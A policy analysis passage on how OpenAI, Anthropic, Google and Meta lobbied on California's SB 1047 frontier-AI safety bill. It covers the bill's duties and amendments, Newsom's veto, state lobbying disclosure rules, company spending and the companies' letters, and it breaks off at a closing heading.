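# How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied on California's SB 1047

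## The bill, its veto and California's lobbying disclosure rules

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill in the California Legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it to make developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

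Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Meta (which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models) opposed the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill's text changed a good deal in August 2024. California's disclosure rules limit how much of the companies' lobbying an outsider can trace.

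### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom's desk, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model also came under the bill if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would stay in the statute and rise only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, described the targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

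The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of loss from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

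Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Most of the duties applied before training began. The bill required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and adopt a written safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to set out the developer's safeguards, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer was following it. A full shutdown meant halting training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered to companies like Meta that publish their models' weights (the numerical parameters that make a model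 work).

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. After release, the developer had to get an independent audit every year, starting in 2026, and send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

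SB 1047 would have barred developers from stopping employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliating against them. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks. It also applied to warnings about dangerous models that were too small to be covered models. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who had complained.

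Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue for civil penalties. A first violation carried a maximum penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations carried a maximum of 30 percent. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Operators of large computing clusters had separate duties to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A company that both built models and rented out data centers, as Google does, could therefore have duties as both a developer and an operator.

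### The text before and after August

The table compares the June 2024 text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, with the final text from the California Legislature. Wiener made the main changes in mid-August, several of them at Anthropic's request.

| Subject | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | A Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board, reviews developers' certifications, accredits auditors and charges fees | No Division; a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves regulations, and developers' filings go to the attorney general |
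| Standard for the SSP | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| Compliance paper | Yearly certification, under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| Civil penalties | No stated requirement of harm | Only if the violation causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety |
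| Court orders | Injunction, shutdown or deletion of the model, but only after harm or under imminent risk | Injunction, with no stated requirement of harm |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Independent yearly audit, from 2026 |
| Publication | SSP goes to the Division | Developer publishes a redacted SSP |
| Prices | Developers and cluster operators must publish uniform price schedules | No such duty |

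The change from the June wording's "assurance" to "care" meant that a developer would be judged on its conduct instead of having to vouch for a result. Under "reasonable care," the ordinary standard of negligence law, courts look at what the developer did and whether a sensible developer would have done more. The final text required courts to consider the quality of the SSP, how faithfully the company followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models. Critics still objected that no developer could be confident about what strangers might do with its model. Supporters answered that the standard did not demand certainty and that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law.

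The changes weakened but did not end the state's power to act over poor precautions before anyone was harmed. The attorney general could no longer seek a penalty for a bad safety and security protocol (SSP) alone, but could still seek one for an imminent threat or ask a court for an injunction.

Some changes did not favor the companies. The final bill would have required audits two years earlier than the June text, and developers would have had to publish at least a redacted version of their safety and security protocols. On balance, though, it would have required less of developers and created a smaller state apparatus to oversee them.

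### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three Senate committees then approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, according to the action history on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly committee's official analysis gives the same Senate count.

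Opposition grew in the Assembly. The privacy committee voted 8–0 in June, the Judiciary Committee 9–1 on July 2, and the Appropriations Committee 11–3 on August 15, when it sent the bill on with the main amendments. The amended text appeared on August 19, and further edits followed on August 22. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28 (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 2024). Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed 30–9 on August 29. The number of senators voting no had risen from one in May to nine, even though the bill had become milder in most respects.

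The bill went to Newsom on September 9. He had not committed to signing it. On September 17, he expressed doubts about it at a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce, warning of a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

Newsom vetoed the bill twelve days later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the covered ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large system would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis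 of where AI capabilities were heading, and warned against curtailing innovation.

In his veto message, Newsom conceded a lot to the bill's supporters. He endorsed mandatory safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He also rejected the argument that California has no role in regulating the national security side of AI. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing.

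Taken at face value, Newsom's first objection is an argument for covering more models, including those of smaller developers, and few of the bill's opponents wanted that. His worry about innovation was much closer to their own arguments. His veto message named no AI developer and cited no company's letter, so it is weak evidence about whose lobbying worked.

Many others lobbied on the bill too. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, campaigned against it, as did Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other California members of Congress opposed it. So did AI researchers including Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Technology trade associations had been on record against it since at least June.

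The bill's supporters included its three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice. In Sacramento, "sponsor" can mean an outside group that promotes a bill as well as its legislative author. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also backed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 120 Hollywood figures and Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed large models itself. On the day of the veto, the sponsors called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

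### How California discloses lobbying

Anyone who pays to influence California legislation may have to report it under the Political Reform Act. The Fair Political Practices Commission, a state agency, interprets and enforces the rules. The reports go into Cal-Access, the Secretary of State's public database. According to the commission's *Lobbying Rules*, the act covers only state government, so a company's lobbying in Washington does not appear in Cal-Access.

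The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Filer* (2019), a chapter of its manual, gives two tests for whether someone paid to communicate with officials is a lobbyist. An in-house lobbyist works for one employer and spends at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with officials. A contract lobbyist works for clients and earns $2,000 or more in a month for such communication. A company becomes a "lobbyist employer" if it employs an in-house lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm to contact officials, however little it pays the firm. Hiring a firm only to monitor or draft bills does not count.

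Under these tests, company employees can have a good deal of contact with officials without registering as lobbyists. A policy executive who spends a quarter of the month talking to legislators does not qualify as a lobbyist. Speaking to an official as a subject expert also does not count as direct communication if the company's registered lobbyist is in the room, so an AI company can bring its researchers to a meeting without registering them.

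Disclosure starts with registration filings, which show who worked for whom and from what date. A company with its own lobbyist registers with the state. A company that only hires a lobbying firm signs an authorization, and the firm adds the client to its own registration.

Quarterly reports are due one month after each quarter ends, according to the California Secretary of State. Reports for July–September 2024, the quarter that included the August amendments, the final votes and the veto, were due on October 31, a month after Newsom's decision. They must also cover lobbying of the governor, because the commission's definition of legislative action includes signing or vetoing a bill.

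The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More* lists four categories of spending that a lobbyist employer reports: payments to lobbying firms, payments to lobbyists, "activity expenses" such as meals and receptions that benefit officials, and "other payments to influence legislative or administrative action". According to the commission's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), the last category includes office overhead for lobbying, consultants, polling, advertisements that urge the public to contact legislators, and the pay of non-clerical staff who are not lobbyists but spend at least 10 percent of a month on lobbying work. A policy executive's salary would be reported here, at least in part. Companies must itemize payments of $2,500 or more and attach a code for the type of spending, such as A for advertising or R for research,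 but the code does not identify a bill.

Ordinary dues to a trade association do not count as payments to influence legislation. If the association lobbies, it files its own reports, and a member company's filing does not show the company's share of the effort. The standard form has a space for the numbers of the bills a company "actively lobbied" but none for whether it supported them, opposed them or wanted them amended. That information has to come from the company's letters and public statements or from the Legislature's analyses.

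The biggest limitation for anyone studying a single bill is that the form puts all the bills in one list and all the money in one total. The Fair Political Practices Commission manual includes a completed sample for a fictional California Care Providers' Association. In one quarter the association lobbied on five bills and one regulation, and reported:

| Category | Amount |
|---|---|
| In-house lobbyists | $62,021.04 |
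| Lobbying firms | $9,000.00 |
| Activity expenses | $12,616.80 |
| Other payments to influence | $32,919.12 |
| Total | $116,556.96 |

The association's report does not show how much it spent on any one bill, such as AB 268. Dividing the total by six gives $19,426.16, but nothing in the form supports an equal split. The association might have made one phone call about AB 268 or worked on it for nearly the whole quarter, and the report would look the same. The lobbying firm's own report links the $9,000 fee to three bills, including AB 268, but does not divide the fee among them or give any information about the other $107,556.96.

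A filer's reported total shows what it disclosed spending on a particular bill only if it lobbied on that bill alone all quarter. Another sample in the manual, for the fictional XYZ Company, lists a single bill and $14,506.04, so the full amount applies to that bill. If a company lists SB 1047 among other bills, the total is only an upper limit on what it disclosed spending on SB 1047 that quarter.

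## Google and Meta: early opposition, trade associations and large lobbying budgets

Trade associations led the industry's opposition to SB 1047 in the spring of 2024. Eight of them wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26, about seven weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. For its June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 organizations that opposed the bill outright. They included the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, but not Google or Meta. By mid-August both companies had written to lawmakers in their own names.

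### Meta's letter

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter on a Tuesday in June 2024. Press accounts don't give the exact date and quote only parts of the letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta had never before publicly attacked state AI regulation.

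Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe development but objected to the means. One objection was that the bill required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed, "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

There were indeed few agreed tests for these risks, and the federal government published draft guidance on evaluating them only in July. But the bill would have had each developer choose its own tests and write them into its safety and security protocol, rather than prescribing a benchmark. The Assembly committee's staff thought the required assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Meta's main risk was that it would have to choose its tests without knowing whether a court would later find them adequate.

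Sherman also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said the bill would close off a way for small businesses and startups to compete. Wiener answered the same day: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." He said he was grateful for the feedback but that some in the tech sector opposed any AI regulation, however narrow.

Wiener was right that very few startups would spend $100 million training a model, but Meta's argument was about startups that build products on models larger companies give away. If those companies stopped giving models away, the startups could suffer even though the bill didn't cover them.

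Meta did not publicly list amendments that would win its support. At a meeting in early August, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". After Wiener announced his amendments the following week, Meta declined to discuss them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

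### The open-source argument

Meta had more at stake in SB 1047 than the other three developers because it publishes the weights of its Llama models. People had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

According to this argument, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, cut off those who misuse it and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights permanently gives up these powers. Anyone with a copy can train it further, which can remove the developer's safeguards or add dangerous knowledge that the developer left out. Yet SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for the risks of many such altered copies ("covered model derivatives"). A cautious developer might stop publishing weights, and the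 startups and academics who rely on free models would then lose access to the best ones.

The Assembly committee's staff took this seriously and quantified it. People who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for it only if the fine-tuning used more computing power than the bill's threshold, which was nearly a third of the amount that made a model "covered". Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible.

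But a model can change with far less training than that. The staff cited OpenAI's guidance that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). They compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training. On those figures, a model starts to change after further training on one 65-millionth as many tokens as it was originally trained on. The developer would have had to guarantee the safety of every version modified by at least that much but less than the threshold, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

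In June, Wiener and the committee addressed one part of the objection, critics' warning that the shutdown duty would force developers to build a kill switch into every model. The amendments let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and excluded altered copies outside the developer's control. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Wiener said he had never meant the duty to cover open-source models. Opponents continued to describe the provision as a kill switch for open-source AI.

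The committee's response on fine-tuning was weaker. It kept the existing threshold but allowed the state to adjust it by regulation from 2027, as evidence emerged about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The final text also added a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning.

These changes spared Meta from having to recall copies it could not reach, but they did not settle what it would have to do before releasing a model. The August change to "reasonable care" helped, but it is hard to say which precautions are reasonable if a stranger can cheaply undo them. One answer is that the developer should test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and publish the weights only if the results are tolerable. The bill would then have blocked the open release of a model only if cheap modification made it capable of causing a catastrophe. Supporters could reasonably say that this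 was the bill's purpose, but Meta could also reasonably fear that it would block the open release of its most capable future models.

Organizations with less money at stake than Meta also worried about open source. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8 that they supported his goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. After the August amendments, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do and to look for alternatives. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics or open-source communities. The AI Alliance had raised similar concerns in May, but it is not independent of Meta, which launched the group with IBM.

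In an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might not release models in California. As evidence, she cited Meta's recent decision to withhold advanced multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from Europe. The example shows that Meta was willing to withhold a product over regulation, but it is weaker evidence that the regulation made release unreasonable, since a company that dislikes a law can make such a prediction come true by choosing not to release its product.

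### Google's letter

Much less of Google's letter is public. The Markup quoted only Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The article described the recipients only as lawmakers and gave no date, signatory or list of requests. The article appeared shortly before the Appropriations Committee's vote on August 15, so the letter predates the main amendments. The quoted phrase does not show whether Google wanted particular changes or wanted the bill to fail.

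Google's interests differed slightly from Meta's because Google's cloud business also exposed it to the bill's rules for operators of computing clusters. The trade associations repeatedly attacked those rules.

The Markup found little about the bill's whistleblower protections in the lengthy letters from Meta, Google and Microsoft, and Google declined to comment on the protections. The companies concentrated on the bill's testing and safety duties.

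### The trade associations

The California Chamber of Commerce organized the main coalition against SB 1047. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, a technology trade group, signed the coalition's March letter (CCIA, 2024). The letter called the bill vague, technically infeasible in places and inconsistent with federal efforts. It also objected to the proposed Frontier Model Division and to the perjury clause.

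At that stage, the bill called for developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. In the letter's strongest argument, the coalition pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and called this a "catch-22".

By June the advance determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could show beforehand that its model would lack hazardous capabilities. The Assembly committee agreed with the Chamber's complaint, which its analysis quoted at length, and abolished the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would now have to adopt safeguards and assess its risks, which was probably not the result the coalition had hoped for.

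According to Lovely, all four developers belonged to TechNet, as did Amazon and Apple. Membership is weak evidence of what each company wanted, because TechNet opposed the bill outright while Anthropic was negotiating amendments to it, and OpenAI took no public position of its own until August. Lovely suggested that some companies were letting their associations speak for them, which is plausible, but a membership list is not enough to identify which ones. The coalition's letters list associations but no companies, so it is unclear from them whether any of the four belonged to the California Chamber of Commerce.

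The Chamber of Progress, another technology group, opposed the bill separately. The Assembly committee's analysis does not identify the group's members. The group argued that the bill would entrench the biggest companies by treating the largest existing models, and models built on them, more favorably than new ones. This argument is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Google and Meta, which were among the biggest companies. The group's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also collected criticism from other opponents, including the AI Alliance.

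The coalition did not soften after the August amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators to vote no, conceded that the changes had touched on perjury and the timing of training but said they missed "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated most of these points in a letter of September 6 asking Newsom for a veto, on behalf of 14 organizations including TechNet and CCIA. The remaining objections were these:

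- Developers would be liable for what strangers did with their models. The coalition compared this to holding the maker of a sound engine responsible for any dangerous car that someone later built around it.
- Cluster operators would have to collect personal data from customers and predict their intentions, which might drive business to cloud providers abroad.
- The definition of critical harm was too broad and covered even automated phishing campaigns.
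- The bill measured a model's size and cost instead of its capabilities, and so would miss dangerous small models.

The first three are overstated. The coalition wrote that developers would be "automatically liable", but the final text held them to reasonable care. A phishing campaign would have counted only if it did damage on the bill's catastrophic scale. Both documents say that cluster operators would have to predict whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model, but the Assembly committee had replaced "deploy" with "train" in June. The same phrase appears in the March letter, so the coalition seems to have carried some of its text forward without checking it against the amended bill.

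The fourth objection, that smaller models could present greater risks than large ones, was stronger, and it matches Newsom's main reason for the veto. The coalition had been making it since March. Newsom may have taken it from the coalition, but many other people were making it by September.

In its veto request, the coalition also offered to support an executive order, or a bill the following year, perhaps built on the federal AI Safety Institute's new standards. NetChoice (2024), another technology trade association, was less conciliatory in a separate joint letter to Newsom. It dismissed the harms in the bill as theoretical because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but the bill was intended to prevent such harm before it first occurred.

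### Lobbyists and spending

Google reported more than $10.7 million in California lobbying for July through September 2024, the quarter in which the Legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. No organization had reported a larger quarterly total in a decade (CalMatters, 2024). Google had averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, and its previous quarterly record was $1.3 million (LAist, *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*, 2024).

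Most of the $10 million went to Google's fight against two bills that would have made large platforms help pay for journalism, not to lobbying on AI regulation. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 886 would have required the platforms to pay a fee or negotiate with news outlets for the use of their work. State Senator Steve Glazer proposed a rival charge on the platforms, which he estimated would raise $500 million a year. In August Wicks dropped her bill in exchange for a deal in which Google would pay $55 million into a newsroom fund over five years and $70 million for an AI accelerator.

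Google's own disclosure shows two very large payments to associations that ran television and social media advertisements against the journalism bills:

| Google's reported lobbying, July–September 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payment to CCIA | $7 million |
| Payment to the California Taxpayers Association | $2.75 million |
| Everything else | about $1 million |
| Total | about $10.7 million |

CCIA was also part of the coalition against SB 1047, so some of the $7 million could have gone to that campaign. Any such amount was probably small. The associations reported spending a combined $9.7 million on media consulting, almost exactly what Google had paid them, and CalMatters tied their advertisements to the two journalism bills.

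That leaves about $1 million for everything else. Google listed more than 30 bills for the quarter, along with the governor's office and several state agencies, and did not break down its spending among them. Its disclosed spending on SB 1047 in the decisive quarter was therefore at most about $1 million, and probably much less. Even without the advertising, Google's lobbying spending was nearly four times its usual quarterly total.

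Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, played down Google's lobbying against it. He said that Google was a leading voice against the bill but seemed to put more effort into the journalism bills. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he said of its work on SB 1047. Most of what he saw was online and on social media rather than in the Capitol.

Google also gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis on September 13. Both houses had already voted on SB 1047. Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign it, and he was not among that day's recipients.

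Meta spent far less, reporting nearly $366,000 for the third quarter, while Amazon reported $918,000. Meta's total cannot be attributed to SB 1047 either, because the company was also fighting the journalism bills and had threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram. LAist gave no figures for Meta's other quarters, the last of which began after the veto.

LAist and CalMatters did not name the lobbyists behind these totals. The California Secretary of State's *The Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (2023) lists each lobbyist employer's in-house lobbyists and outside firms. Sherman and McKinley spoke publicly for Meta, but their job titles do not show whether they were registered lobbyists.

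Both companies' ordinary lobbying seems to have grown after SB 1047. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on state lobbying in 2025, its highest total since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Its average quarterly spending that year was about three times what it spent in the quarter when SB 1047 was vetoed. Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025, compared with about $1.5 million in the first nine months of 2024, excluding the two association payments. With those payments included, its reported spending fell steeply from 2024 to 2025.

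In July 2025 Meta also put $20 million into a new political committee to support California candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads, whose only other funder was the venture capital firm SV Angel.

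## OpenAI: a first Sacramento lobbyist and a late letter of opposition

OpenAI had never lobbied California officials before 2024. It hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED, when SB 1047 was already before the Legislature. It took no public position of its own on the bill until August, after Wiener had made his main amendments.

### A small lobbying operation

OpenAI reported spending nearly $140,000 on state lobbying in 2024, according to CalMatters. All lobbying in California that year totaled about $540 million (CalMatters, 2025), so OpenAI accounted for roughly $1 in every $3,900. In the third quarter alone, Meta spent more than two and a half times OpenAI's total for the year.

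Only part of the $140,000 can have gone to SB 1047. KQED reported that OpenAI also lobbied against AB 2930, which would have outlawed discriminatory AI and made developers assess their systems for discrimination, and supported AB 3211, which would have required AI companies to label AI-generated content. Both bills failed. OpenAI may have lobbied on other bills too, since KQED was not listing the bills in the company's filings. Neither KQED nor CalMatters named the lobbyist or said whether OpenAI had hired an employee or an outside firm.

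The total may also leave out much of what OpenAI's executives did about the bill. The company would have to report their pay only if they spent at least a tenth of a month on such work, and writing a letter to a senator takes far less time than that.

### The letter of August 21

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's position in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*, a letter to Wiener dated August 21, 2024. He thanked Wiener for his staff's "engagement with us over the last several months", so the two sides had been talking privately while TechNet, to which OpenAI belonged, publicly opposed the bill.

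It is not clear what OpenAI asked for in those talks. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode (formerly Encode Justice) said OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047. That suggests OpenAI sought specific changes, but Calvin is hardly neutral because he has worked for two of the bill's three sponsors.

Kwon's letter requested no amendments. He marked it "OPPOSE" and sent copies to Newsom, the leader of the Senate and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI also emailed it to the press. The letter came two days after the amended text appeared and a week before the Assembly voted. Kwon mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but not the Frontier Model Division, which the amendments had removed, so he seems to have been objecting to the milder version of the bill. Anthropic sent Newsom a much more favorable letter on the same day.

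### The case for leaving it to Washington

Kwon first argued that the federal government should manage the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the bill targeted, because they bear on national security. He wrote that it has the expertise, in the Commerce Department and its AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies, and that it can also handle the international side of a crisis.

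This argument is most persuasive for weapons. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester may need classified knowledge that California's agencies lack. But the bill also covered cyberattacks on infrastructure and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, and states have always helped protect their residents from crime. Newsom also rejected the argument, although he vetoed the bill.

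Kwon also argued that experts are scarce, and that states competing with Washington for them would dilute the expertise available to every agency and make policy less effective. This objection would have been stronger in June, when the bill still created a new state office to review developers' filings. The August text left testing to developers and most of the checking to independent auditors. California would still have needed some specialists for the board and the attorney general's office, but hiring them would probably not have deprived federal agencies of many.

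He also warned of a "patchwork of state laws". A developer could face different testing and reporting rules in every state, and complying with all of them could be costly even if each state's rules were sensible. This was a reasonable worry. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI safety laws, as the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* notes.

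Kwon's argument that California should defer to federal rules depended on there being a federal alternative. He cited several international declarations, the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had secured from leading developers in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI of that October. He then wrote that members of Congress had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and gave three examples that OpenAI supported. By his description, one would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would train workers and teach students about AI. None of the three, as he described them, would require developers to test their models or take any other precaution.

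The rest of his case was economic. He wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He cited Lofgren's and Pelosi's warnings but gave no evidence of his own, and he did not say that OpenAI itself would leave.

Kwon did leave some work to the states, which could deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centers and power plants. In 2024, OpenAI supported the labeling bill, which is close to the subject of deepfakes, but lobbied against AB 2930, which covered bias in hiring among other things. A Senate committee later narrowed AB 2930 to employment alone, and the bill's author withdrew it. OpenAI's opposition to AB 2930 makes Kwon's offer look less generous, though a company can oppose one bill on hiring bias and still think that states should regulate the subject.

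### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered the same day. OpenAI's letter, he said, "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill".

Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kwon objected to responsibilities that the bill's provisions gave to state bodies. He named the safety and security protocols (SSPs), the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models.

Wiener was right about the substance, however. OpenAI objected almost entirely to the regulation coming from California instead of the federal government. Kwon did not argue that the tests were impossible, that "reasonable care" was too vague or that the penalties were too high, and he did not mention the audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or the whistleblower protections. Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, had attacked the duties the bill would impose on developers. OpenAI's position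 left little to negotiate over, because Wiener could soften a duty, as he did for Anthropic, but could not make a state bill federal.

He also overstated OpenAI's position. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he said that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", above all the aim of safe development. Where OpenAI did not object to a duty, that did not mean it agreed the duty was workable.

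Wiener pointed out that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would still be covered. Fortune (2024) quoted him calling the threat that companies would leave a "tired argument".

This is a good answer to the claim that companies would move to escape the bill, but a weaker one to Lofgren's other warning, which Kwon also quoted, that companies might stay put but "simply not release models in California". A company that did no business in the state would have escaped the bill, but it would also have given up a very large market. The threat was therefore more believable for a single risky model than for all of a developer's models.

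Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said that it had not done so and that he doubted it would. He added that, under OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and its residents would still be waiting for Congress to protect their data. So far he has been right. In May 2026, Politico described Congress as still deadlocked on AI legislation.

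He also argued that the bill would strengthen national security by making companies test their products thoroughly, and that it required large developers only to do what they had already promised. Kwon had cited the same promises as evidence that Washington was already dealing with the problem, and had written that they reinforced OpenAI's "existing practices". If so, the testing itself can't have been much of a burden for OpenAI, but SB 1047 would have added a penalty for breaking the promise.

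### Current and former employees

Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, made the same point more sharply the next day. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition.

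They replied to Kwon that existing federal efforts and the bills he cited did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They argued that California did not need to wait for Congress, because a later federal law could override the state's. They also said that OpenAI had made similar warnings of a developer exodus over the European Union's AI Act, and the exodus had not happened.

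The best reply to Kwon's fear of a patchwork is that Congress could override conflicting state rules with a single standard, so passing SB 1047 would not have closed off the federal route. Until Congress acted, though, companies would have had to comply with the state law, perhaps for a long time.

Drawing on their time at OpenAI, Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and that it had made departing staff sign away the right to criticize it or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. The first claim supports making safety procedures enforceable, which was the point of the bill's rules on SSPs. The whistleblower clause would have only partly addressed the agreements with departing staff, since it protected reports to state officials but not public criticism.

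They admitted that none of these incidents had caused catastrophic harm. They thought this was because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet, not because companies had processes that could handle them.

Saunders and Kokotajlo's charge of hypocrisy is less convincing. They wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly called for AI regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. But Altman had made his best-known request to Congress, and someone can want a federal law without wanting a Californian one. The one broader statement they quoted, that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", is hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter. They also wrote that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, but as former employees they were better placed to describe its safety practices than its motives for lobbying.

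On September 9, the day the bill reached Newsom, a larger group wrote to him in support of it. According to Wikipedia's article on the bill, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed. Three of those five companies, counting DeepMind as part of Google, opposed the bill. The signatures show that not everyone who built these companies' models shared their official positions. The total is a poor guide to opinion inside OpenAI, because it combines five companies and includes former employees.

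### From opposition to matching state laws

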